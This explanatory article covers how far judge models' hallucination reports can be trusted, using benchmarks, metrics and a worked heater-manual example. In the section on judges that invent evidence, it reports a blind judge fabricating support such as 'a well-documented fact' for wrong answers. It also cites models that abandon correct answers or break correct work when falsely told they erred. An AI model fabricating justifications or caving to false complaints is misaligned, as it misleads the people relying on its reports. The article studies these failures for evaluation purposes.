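# How reliable are judge models' reports of hallucination when checked against reference texts?

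## What a judge's report claims, and what each claim is checked against

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that reads another model's answer and reports whether it is acceptable and what is wrong with it. One fault it can report is hallucination, which is content that the answer presents as fact but its source material does not support. That source material is called the reference. It might be an article the model had to summarise, or passages a search system fetched before the model replied. A reference answer, by contrast, is an example of a correct answer that someone wrote in advance, often only a few words long. Researchers sometimes call both "the reference", so readers have to check which one the judge had.

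Companies use judges to check summaries and the output of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves passages and a model answers from them. Researchers also use judges to score benchmarks. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,719 requests for summaries, answers and rewrites, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Three judge models then decided whether the document supported everything in each response. The second version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the requests but updates the judges, so a model's score can change between versions even if the model does not.

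### What judges return

A judge's report is its full output about an answer: the verdict, the list of faults, any quotations, the reasons and the confidence. Commercial products tend to deliver these parts together. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, which checks answers generated from retrieved passages, returns a "yes" or "no" and a rationale that lists which statements the passages support and which they do not, with quotations from the passages. "Yes" labels the answer as grounded, and "no" flags something in it as hallucinated.

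OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a filter that checks a model's reply against a store of the developer's own files. Its full output has a true-or-false flag, a confidence between 0 and 1, a sentence of reasoning, a type of fault, and separate lists of hallucinated and verified statements. In the sample output, the judge flags a price of $299 a month for a premium plan, with confidence 0.95, because it contradicts the documents. By default, the developer gets only the flag and the confidence, because leaving out the reasoning cuts the median waiting time by 40% on average. When the judge produces malformed output, the filter returns "not flagged" with confidence 0.0 and an error message, so a developer who reads only the flag will mistake the failure for a clean result.

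Other formats are more or less detailed. One prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested has the judge label each sentence of the answer and add a short rationale and, where possible, an excerpt from the document. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, has its judge rate whether the context supports an assertion by giving only a 0, 1 or 2. Researchers can compare many such ratings with human decisions, but they can't check the reason for any single rating because the judge doesn't state one.

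### Three statements in one complaint

The following example is constructed. The reference is a page from the manual of a heater, the X200. According to the manual, the heater has a two-year warranty, warranty claims must be in writing, and the owner should clean the filter monthly. A model answers a customer's question as follows: the X200 has a three-year warranty, claims must be in writing, the filter needs cleaning every month, and the heater meets the safety standard EN 60335. The judge flags the answer and makes three complaints:

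- the warranty term is wrong;
- the answer promises free repairs, which the manual does not offer;
- the safety standard is invented.

A judge's report of hallucination can contain three claims: that the answer contains X, that the reference does not support X, and that X is made up. A reader can check the first claim against the answer and the second against the reference. The third depends on facts outside both texts.

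| Complaint | Is it in the answer? | Does the reference support it? | Is it made up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong warranty term | Yes, "three-year" | No, the manual gives two years | Open; the judge does not allege it |
| Free repairs | No | No | Nothing to test |
| Invented safety standard | Yes | No, the manual mentions no standard | The standard exists; whether the heater meets it is open |

The warranty complaint is correct regardless of how the model arrived at three years, and anyone can confirm it by comparing two sentences.

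The judge's complaint about free repairs is false because the answer never promised them. A reader who goes straight to the manual will find no support for free repairs there and may conclude that the judge was right, so the check against the answer has to come before the check against the reference.

The judge is right that the manual does not mention the safety standard, but wrong to suggest that the standard does not exist. IEC (2021), the international standards body for electrical equipment, publishes IEC 60335-2-30 on the safety of household room heaters, to be read together with a general part, IEC 60335-1. The prefix EN marks the European editions. A certificate or test report could show whether the X200 meets the standard, but the manual page cannot. From the answer and the manual page alone, the most a judge could know about the standard is that the manual does not mention it, and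 only an informed judge, which sees both the answer and the reference, could establish this, because a blind judge sees only the answer.

### Supported, contradicted, absent

A claim is one checkable statement taken from an answer. It is supported if it follows from the reference, contradicted if it conflicts with the reference, and absent if the reference neither states nor denies it. The heater answer makes four claims. The ones about written claims and monthly cleaning are supported, the one about the warranty is contradicted, and the one about the standard is absent.

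A claim can follow from a reference text without appearing in it word for word. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave human annotators an article stating that a company will pick, pack and ship products. The claim that the company "handles fulfillment logistics" counts as supported because it paraphrases the article. Another article quotes a man named Docter on a film sequel, and the answer calls him the chief creative officer of Pixar. That claim counts as "Not Mentioned" because the article does not give his position.

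Relative to a reference text, a hallucination is a claim that the text contradicts or does not contain. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) recount the older terms for these two kinds in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*: intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic ones add information that can't be verified from it. The field has no agreed definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for errors that a model states with confidence, but only 35% of the papers they audited define it that way.

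The word "unsupported" is used in two ways. In ordinary usage, it includes contradicted claims. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) explains that lack of support is strictly weaker than contradiction. In many output formats, though, "unsupported" is a separate label from "contradictory" and covers only claims that are absent from the reference text. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, Google's agent toolkit uses both labels, along with "disputed" and "not applicable", and then reduces them to a single score, the percentage of sentences that are supported or not applicable. If each claim in the heater answer had its own sentence, the answer would score 50%. It would score the same if its absent claim were contradicted instead, although it could then do the customer more harm.

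Many judges give a single verdict on the whole answer, so one unsupported sentence is enough for the answer to count as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues illustrate this rule with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The source passage includes the dates and the description of the battle as a turning point, but not the figure of over 50,000 casualties, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. A judge may therefore flag a long answer because of a single number, and the reader cannot tell unless the judge also lists the faults.

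### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful to a reference if the reference supports everything in it. It is true if the world is as the answer describes. Valjakka and colleagues write the two standards as rules for labelling an answer. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives sufficient evidence for c:

- Faithfulness: the answer is hallucinated if it has any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
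- Factual correctness: the answer is hallucinated if R contradicts any claim c, or if any c is a specific factual claim and is false.

The two rules give the same verdict on a correct short answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that conflicts with the reference. They differ on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. Only the faithfulness rule counts that answer as hallucinated.

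The reference itself can also be wrong. Under the annotation guidelines of Chen and colleagues, annotators must choose "Supported" if the article supports an answer, even when the answer is clearly false by common knowledge. A heater manual could likewise be out of date. If the manufacturer had since extended the warranty to three years, the model's answer would be true but unfaithful to the manual, and the judge's complaint would still be correct as a statement about the manual.

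The right standard depends on the task. A summary should stick to its article, so faithfulness is the natural test. For general-knowledge questions with a reference answer of a few words, a strict faithfulness test marks down any answer that adds a correct detail. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect by running seven judges with differently worded prompts on 900 question–answer pairs that a person had labelled for factual correctness. In most pairings of a judge with an answering model, the judge agreed more closely with the human labels when the prompt asked about factual correctness than when it asked about faithfulness. Some of a judge's apparent unreliability therefore arises because its prompt asks a different question from the one the human labeller had in mind.

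Developers sometimes replace the judge with an entailment model, a small model that scores whether one text follows from another and generates no text. The score measures only the relation between the two texts, so it does not distinguish true additions from false ones, and changing the prompt does not help.

Some evaluators add a second check. LatticeFlow, a vendor of AI evaluations, first compares each claim in an answer with the retrieved passages. If a claim fails, LatticeFlow compares it with a ground-truth answer and counts it as a hallucination only if it fails there too. This avoids penalizing a model for correct details that the passages lack. But the ground-truth answer may omit those details too. A short answer about the X200's warranty, for example, would not mention safety standards.

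### Fabrication

Fabrication is the strongest of these findings. It means that content presented as real has no source or real counterpart anywhere, such as a court case that never took place or a standard that no body ever issued. Establishing a fabrication requires a search outside both texts that is thorough enough to have found the item if it existed.

The literature uses "fabrication" more loosely than the strict definition. *HAD* (2025), which presents a set of hallucination detectors, comes close to the strict sense. Its taxonomy separates fabrications from claims that contradict established knowledge, and defines a "fabricated entity" as a name, concept or object without any basis in the real world. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies "context fabrication" to any generated text that goes beyond the material in the prompt or the retrieved passages.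 The heater's safety standard is therefore a fabrication in the survey's sense but not in the strict one. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" as the name for hallucination in general. Until someone has looked further, it is safest to read "invented" or "fabricated" in a judge's report as "absent from the reference".

### Measuring a judge

To test a judge, researchers compare its flags with human labels of which items are hallucinated. An item can be a whole answer or a single claim. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of hallucinated items that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of non-hallucinated items that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. Papers often report the complements of sensitivity and specificity, which are the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.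 The meaning of these rates depends on which outcome a paper counts as "positive". Jacovi and colleagues count a grounded answer as positive, so their false positives are hallucinations that the judge missed.

In the heater example, the judge flagged both hallucinated claims and neither of the sound ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are perfect. The complaint about free repairs affects neither figure, because it matches no claim in the answer. It does lower precision, to two out of three if a flag counts as correct whenever it picks out a claim that the reference contradicts or lacks. If the word "invented" must also be right, precision falls to one out of three.

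Plain accuracy is the share of items on which judge and human labels agree. It is misleading when most items contain no hallucinations, because a judge that never flags anything will score well. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for agreement between any two labellers. It equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

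Published results show how far these measures can diverge. Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with two prompts, one asking for a single verdict on the whole answer and the other for a label on every sentence. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, on TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers from retrieved passages. The table restates their figures with hallucination as the thing to detect. Where a paper does not report a measure, the table gives a value calculated from the rates it does report.

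| Measure | GPT-4o, one verdict | GPT-4o, sentence by sentence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The judge in the first column has the highest accuracy of the three, but it missed about 94% of the hallucinated answers. Claude and GPT-4o were tested on different sets, so the last column can't be used to rank one against the other. The two GPT-4o columns share a test set, and changing only the prompt turned a judge that was close to useless into one that caught two thirds of the hallucinations.

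Judges with similar raw agreement can also have very different kappas. In one validation in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a judge matched the human labels on 83.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.750. GPT-4o's agreement was 85%, but its kappa was 0.08. Valjakka and colleagues' two human annotators disagreed on some of the 300 items they both labelled (kappa 0.808), so some of a judge's apparent errors will be on items where two careful people would also disagree.

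## What the judge must be shown

A judge's results depend on the texts supplied with its prompt as well as the prompt's wording, because some errors can't be detected from the answer alone.

### One answer, two sets of passages

A user asked a retrieval-augmented assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The exchange comes from RAGTruth, a collection of such answers with errors marked by human annotators, who labeled this answer as contradicting its passages. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge the answer three times without the passages, and it never flagged an error. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the first passage, which gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly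 up to $500.

If the passages had said nothing about cost, the same answer would have been correct. A blind judge receives identical input in both cases, so it flags the answer with the same probability, q, in each. Its sensitivity, the probability that it catches the error when the passages give a price, is q. Its specificity, the probability that it accepts the correct answer when they do not, is 1 − q. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so it is 0.5, no better than chance, however suspicious or lenient the judge is.

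Kumar and colleagues give a general form of this condition. Let w be the material an answer was supposed to respect, y the answer, and a(y, w) the correct verdict. Let h(w) be whatever the judge receives in place of w. The judge's input is adequate if any two references that look the same to the judge, so that h(w) = h(w′), also lead to the same correct verdict on every possible answer, so that a(y, w) = a(y, w′) whatever y is. Withholding the reference makes all references look the same, so the input is inadequate whenever the correct verdict depends on the reference. The judge can still work from much less than the full text, provided that the omitted parts would not change any verdict.

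A blind judge can use its general knowledge to catch an answer that puts Paris in Italy. But that knowledge doesn't help it check a statement about what three particular passages contain, and it probably doesn't include the warranty term of the X200 heater.

### The same judge with and without the reference

Kumar and colleagues tested how much worse a judge does without a reference by running the same judge with and without it, keeping the rest of the prompt identical. Their seven public datasets cover answers from retrieved passages, news summaries, translation, dialogue, claim checking, instruction following and arithmetic. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The central comparisons also used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list price is 10 to 17 times that of Flash. In these comparisons, the judge without the reference still received a list of the kinds of error to look for.

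The easiest comparison to interpret uses 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. Showing the three judges the document raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The main judge improved on all eleven datasets in the benchmark.

On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the text they considered hallucinated. The researchers compared these quotations with the text that annotators had marked, using the scoring method published with the corpus. This method gives an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and sensitivity S, or 2PS/(P + S). Opus, the strongest judge, scored 0.217 when blind, well below the 0.336 that Flash scored when informed. Opus is more expensive than Flash but scored only slightly higher without the reference passages (0.217 against 0.193). The gap was larger with them (0.476 against 0.336).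 Many judge prompts include the user's question as well as the answer, but adding the question changed each blind judge's F1 by less than 0.02.

The three blind judges scored about equally badly, but another blind judge might do better. A model with wider knowledge might catch more errors about well-known facts, though it would still face the problem of the second floor.

Much of the benefit of a reference comes from preventing false flags. On LLM-AggreFact, the share of supported claims that the main judge wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15% when it was given the document. On FRANK, a dataset of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, so a flag was weak evidence of an error. When given the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Judges given the reference still raise many false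 alarms. On RAGTruth, they flagged 25% to 57% of the text in error-free answers, compared with 73% to 80% for judges without it.

Whether a reference helps a judge find more errors is less certain. In a larger RAGTruth test, with 562 marked errors in 400 answers, the judge described faults in its own words, so the researchers had to match each complaint to a marked error. When a small language model did the matching, the reference raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When a stricter rule counted overlap between the judge's quotes and the marked errors, the judge scored 95% without the reference and 92% with it. The overlap rule favours a judge that quotes most of the answer, because its quotes will overlap nearly every error without locating any of them. The language-model matcher avoids that problem, but no person checked its decisions. A second model agreed with at least 92%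 of them on RAGTruth and was noticeably stricter on FRANK. The FRANK figures depend on this matcher, but the LLM-AggreFact figures and the F1 scores do not.

The reference helped judges little on some tasks. On HaluEval, a dataset of paired correct and hallucinated outputs, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. For translations out of English, the share of errors that judges found fell by 7 to 11 points when they saw the source sentence. Kumar and colleagues classified 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lies. On average, the reference raised the share found by 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the answer and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely within it.

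All three authors work for one company, Hosho. They committed to 83 predictions before running the relevant tests. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. The only record of the predictions is in the authors' private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were made. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, but the contrasts between blind and informed judges mostly held. Those contrasts deserve more weight than the exact size of any one effect, especially one measured in a single run.

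### Reference answers in place of the source

Many evaluation sets already include a reference answer for each item, which a developer could give the judge instead of a long source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, where each article has a human-written summary, and on HaluEval questions that have a single correct answer. The table shows what the judge saw in addition to the output (and, for HaluEval, the question). The 95% and 0.90 entries are calculated from the paper's other figures.

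| Judge also saw | News: faulty sentences flagged | News: correct sentences flagged | News: balanced accuracy | Single-answer questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.90 |

For news summaries, showing the judge only the reference answer worked no better than showing it no reference text. When the judge saw the reference answer along with the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article alone. Two further runs gave nearly the same results.

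This is probably because an article has many acceptable summaries. If a reference summary of the X200 manual mentions the warranty but not the filter, a judge that compares a new summary with it will find no support for a sentence about cleaning the filter monthly, even though the manual supports that sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the reference summary even when they have the article because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this explanation.

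Questions with one correct answer do not have this problem, and on these questions the reference answer helped the judge more than the source did. This is partly because a correct answer repeats the reference answer, which makes it easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more of the hallucinated answers with the reference answer (88%) than with the source (85%).

Reference answers can also help with open-ended tasks when the judge has to choose the better of two outputs. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of eleven judges with those of human annotators. Reference outputs written by GPT-4o raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%, and from 71.0% to 74.5% on a summarisation dataset. The gain was much smaller with earlier prompts that supplied a reference with little instruction on how to use it.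 The successful prompt tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference output. That may be sensible when ranking two responses, but in a hallucination check it would lead the judge to penalise faithful details that the reference output omits.

A judge may disregard a reference answer even when it is the right thing to supply. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade strictly against the reference supplied, so a candidate answer that matched the replacement should have passed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

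Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge's own beliefs, because the loss nearly disappeared when they chose replacements that matched those beliefs. Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce the loss. A more direct instruction cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. The experiment covers only question answering, so it does not establish how often judges override a whole document. It does show that a judge given a text may not use it, though newer models can be much better at using it.

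### Which text, how much of it, and in what form

A judge can also receive the wrong document, for example because a logging error attaches another user's passages. Kumar and colleagues simulated this on RAGTruth by swapping in the source of a different item with the same task and a similar length. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one. Sensitivity, the share of marked errors found, also rose from 61% with no source to 76% with the wrong one, so a developer who measured only sensitivity would have concluded that the wrong document helped. But that document held no evidence about those errors. The judge was complaining about more of the text, and some of the extra complaints matched real errors.

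Irrelevant material did less harm when the judge was also shown the true source. Mixing the source with two, five or ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors the judge found by 2, 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

The judge found almost as many errors with a short extract as with the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors with this extract and 92.7% with the full text. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the researchers' target. When they removed the selected sentences and supplied the rest, false complaints nearly tripled. The selection method therefore matters, because a sound claim will look unsupported if the extract omits the sentence that supports it. Extracts did not help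 the judge on long documents. On HaluEval's summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.680 with the most relevant parts selected and 0.692 without selection.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint had the least downside of the improvements. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while error detection fell by only 0.5 points. Citations also give the reader a specific sentence to check.

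The researchers also tested combinations of the source, the question and a list of requirements stating exactly what counts as a fault, using the same 166 answers. For the language-model judge, the source accounted for the whole 32-point gain in errors found. The requirements removed the most false complaints, about 3.6 per error-free answer, and the question improved neither figure. The researchers made this breakdown after their original prediction about the combinations had failed, so it needs repeating on new data.

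Asking the judge to restate the source before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy on HaluEval's long-document summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. A paraphrase may omit the one detail the verdict depends on, so the original wording is the safer input.

### A judge that writes no text

The judge need not be a large language model if it has the right source. Kumar and colleagues built a judge from a small entailment model instead. Their program represents the answer's claims, the source sentences and the task's requirements as points in a graph, and the entailment model scores the links between them for support or conflict. The program flags claims without adequate support by finding patterns in the graph, and it reports the sentences and scores that led to each flag.

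On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors and the informed language model found 91.5%. The graph raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the language model. The graph arrangement mattered, because the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it simply compared pairs of texts.

The graph handled paraphrase poorly. On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. It reached only 0.621 on LLM-AggreFact, where a purpose-trained checker has a published score of 0.750. The graph depends on the source as much as any other judge does. Without a source, it labelled every claim unsupported, which gave it perfect sensitivity but made its reports useless.

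### Acting on a blind judge's reports

A false complaint does more harm when a system acts on it automatically. Kumar and colleagues sent judges' reports back to the model that wrote the output and asked it to revise. They scored the revisions automatically, without a judge. In a control condition, the model received only an instruction to revise. In another, it received a correct report produced from the scoring program or answer key.

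| Report sent to the model | Instructions: requirements met | Questions: correct answers | Arithmetic: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction-following task had 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as length limits or the use of certain keywords. When given the blind judge's reports, the model fixed 90 failed requirements and broke 331 it had met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The blind reports thus led to no more fixes and about six times as many broken requirements. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as side effects of edits meant to fix something else.

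Repeating the process made the loss larger. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

This judge had unusually little information, since it saw only the response and not the request. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the judge saw the request but not the specific requirements, as might happen if a developer had put them in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 points, whereas it rose by 5.9 points when the model was told only to revise.

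The other two tasks give weaker support for the claim that a blind report is worse than none. In question answering, the judge saw the question but not the source, as is common in practice. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with its reports and by 3.0 with the bare instruction to revise, a difference too small to separate from noise. In arithmetic, the bare instruction did the most damage. The model already had everything it needed to solve the problem, and the instruction led it to change correct solutions.

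When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the blind judge, results again fell on all three tasks. When Haiku was an informed judge, with access to the reference, results rose by 7.1 points on instructions, 15.7 on questions and 5.7 on arithmetic. With Gemini as the informed judge, they rose by only 1.3 points on questions and fell by 2.0 on arithmetic. Access to the reference made useful feedback possible, but the feedback also depended on the judge using the reference accurately.

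Other experiments suggest that wrong reports are so damaging because models tend to respond to any complaint by changing something. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that was told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites work by Mao and colleagues in which agents across six kinds of task damaged correct work after being told that it was faulty. A developer who automates revisions therefore needs to know how often the complaints are right.

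### Judges that invent their own evidence

A judge model given no reference text can miss a hallucination and then make up a reason for approving it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four small judge models, which had to mark short factual answers as true or false and explain why, first from their own knowledge and then with the top three results of a web search.

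The judge Qwen3-14B, working blind, approved Steve Carell as the voice of Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called the answer "a well-documented fact". It reversed its verdict after seeing search results that named Johnny Depp. It also approved Chad as the country with a plain green flag, asserting that Chad's flag is a solid green rectangle, then rejected the answer after reading about Libya's former flag. It corrected a similar mistake about a chocolate bar in the same way.

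In these cases the judge hallucinated while checking for hallucinations. Its explanation looked like evidence but contained nothing the judge had read during the task. A reader can treat such an explanation as a lead to follow up, but should not count it as independent support for the verdict.

Search improved judges' accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points in every combination of judge, answering model and dataset that Badshah and colleagues tested. The largest gain was on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44% to 88% when it judged answers from another copy of itself. The labels used to measure accuracy came from another language model, which compared each answer with reference answers, so these figures do not directly measure agreement with human judgement.

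Badshah and colleagues also let the judge abstain. They measured its uncertainty as the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gave to the verdict "true". This is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as the judge becomes certain. The system accepts the first verdict if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise it searches the web and asks again, then abstains unless the new verdict's uncertainty is below a second threshold. Using items with known labels, the researchers looked for the pair of thresholds that accepted the most verdicts while keeping an upper confidence bound on the error rate below a chosen limit.

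Average error rates stayed within the chosen limit in all 32 combinations, though sometimes only because the system accepted very few verdicts. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the system accepted no verdicts at a 5% limit and 74% at a 20% limit. Choosing thresholds by searching over many pairs weakens the statistical guarantee. After a strict correction for that search, the share accepted at the 20% limit fell from 74% to 30%.

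Much of this improvement seems to have come from the change of prompt, although the paper's text attributes it to the retrieved evidence. The paper's table shows that, at the 20% limit on HotpotQA, the system accepted 5% of verdicts without a second step, 7% when the judge reviewed its own verdict, and 57% when the second step used the search prompt with no search results in it.

Search also left many errors in place. With search results, the judges were still wrong on 12% to 32% of items, depending on the combination. In a closer look at one judge, search made it less certain on 14% to 29% of items. Badshah and colleagues describe four kinds of remaining failure:

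- the search returned pages on the wrong topic;
- the pages were relevant but lacked the necessary fact;
- the pages contained the fact and the judge still reached the wrong verdict, sometimes because the wording did not match exactly;
- the model that supplied the correct labels disagreed with the judge about an answer close to the reference answer.

Web search also tests whether an answer is true, not whether it is faithful to the text it was supposed to follow.

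### Choosing inputs by task

A judge needs every text that could change the correct verdict. This requires first deciding what material the answer was supposed to be consistent with, then giving the judge that material.

| Task | Give the judge | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | The document, with numbered sentences | A reference summary as evidence |
| Answer from retrieved passages | The exact passages the model received | Passages from a later search |
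| Question with one correct answer, judged for correctness | The reference answer, and the source if there is one | Relying on the judge's memory |
| Response to detailed instructions | The full request and any system prompt or policy | The response alone |
| Open factual question with no reference | Search results and the option to abstain | Treating the judge's explanation as evidence |

Developers should save the retrieved passages when the model answers, because they may not be able to recover them later. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months, the old and new sets of three results had an average overlap of 0.47 on one dataset and 0.40 on another, where 1 means identical sets. The saved material also has to be complete and correct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges on a deliberately damaged record.

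Without a trustworthy reference or a useful search result, a developer can still look for signals of uncertainty in the model that gave the answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) studied two: how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times, and how much probability it gives to the words it chooses. Both signals can miss an error that the model makes consistently and confidently. In 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset, the repeated answers all meant roughly the same thing, so the standard measure of disagreement was zero. These signals can help decide which answers a person should check first, but they cannot show that a particular claim is unsupported.

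Readers can use the same table to decide how far to trust a finished report. If the report does not make clear which texts the judge had, they should treat it as a blind judge's report until the developer supplies the full prompt.

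## Checking that the answer says what the judge reports

The first check on a complaint needs only the answer and the judge's report. In the heater example, the complaint about free repairs fails this check. A program can do most of the checking if the judge has to quote the words each complaint is about.

### Matching the quotation to the answer

A basic check has five steps:

1. Require the judge to copy, word for word, the part of the answer behind each complaint.
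2. Convert the quotation and the answer to the same plain format, so that spacing, capitals and styles of punctuation do not matter.
3. Search the answer for the quotation.
4. If the search fails, find the closest passage and accept it only if its similarity exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.
5. Send anything that still fails to a person, or discard it.

Some research systems already require the judge to quote the error. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), models had to return the literal text of each error with a category and a reason. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested legal agents, which search and reason over many steps, and its judge had to return the part of the agent's record that prompted each flag. A judge that reports a hallucination should be able to quote it, because the answer contains it. Omissions can't be quoted, so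 complaints that an answer left something out need separate handling.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of quotations in medical answers, gives workable rules for the second step. Its program puts everything in lower case, converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones, reduces runs of spaces to one, and removes list bullets and reference markers. Converting punctuation is safer than deleting it, because deletion would turn "2.5 kW" into "25 kW". The program also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments on either side occur in the source in the same order. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two to remain. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in legal citations, has similar rules and also leaves words altered with square brackets out of the search. An ellipsis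 can leave out a "not", so anyone who relies on such a quotation should read the omitted text.

The fourth step is necessary because models do not copy text reliably. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models asked to reproduce text tend to correct its typos, capitalization and even factual errors. Correcting factual errors is a problem in a hallucination check, because the judge has to quote sentences that are wrong.

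The choice in the fifth step depends on what the flags are for. *LEMON* (2026) uses a judge to label hallucinated passages in other models' answers, keeps the quotations that match the answer exactly and discards the rest. Discarding is easy and removes flags on text the judge made up, but it also removes real hallucinations that the judge has misquoted. A developer who discards failed quotations should at least count them, because if most of the quotations in a report fail, the judge may have been given the wrong answer to check.

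### The heater complaints

Suppose the judge attached a quotation to each of its three complaints about the X200. For each quotation, the program turns hyphens into spaces and looks for an exact match in the answer. If it finds none, it compares the quotation with every stretch of the answer that has the same number of words, and counts how many words the two share in the same order. The threshold for a match is 80%.

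| Complaint | Judge's quotation | Closest words in the answer | Words shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong warranty term | "The X200 has a 3-year warranty" | "the X200 has a three-year warranty" | 6 of 7 | Accepted as a near match |
| Free repairs | "the warranty covers free repairs" | "has a three-year warranty" | 1 of 5 | Failed |
| Invented safety standard | "meets the safety standard EN 60335" | The same words | 6 of 6 | Exact match |

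A person checks the judge's complaint about free repairs against the answer, finds that none of its four short statements mentions repairs, and strikes the complaint out.

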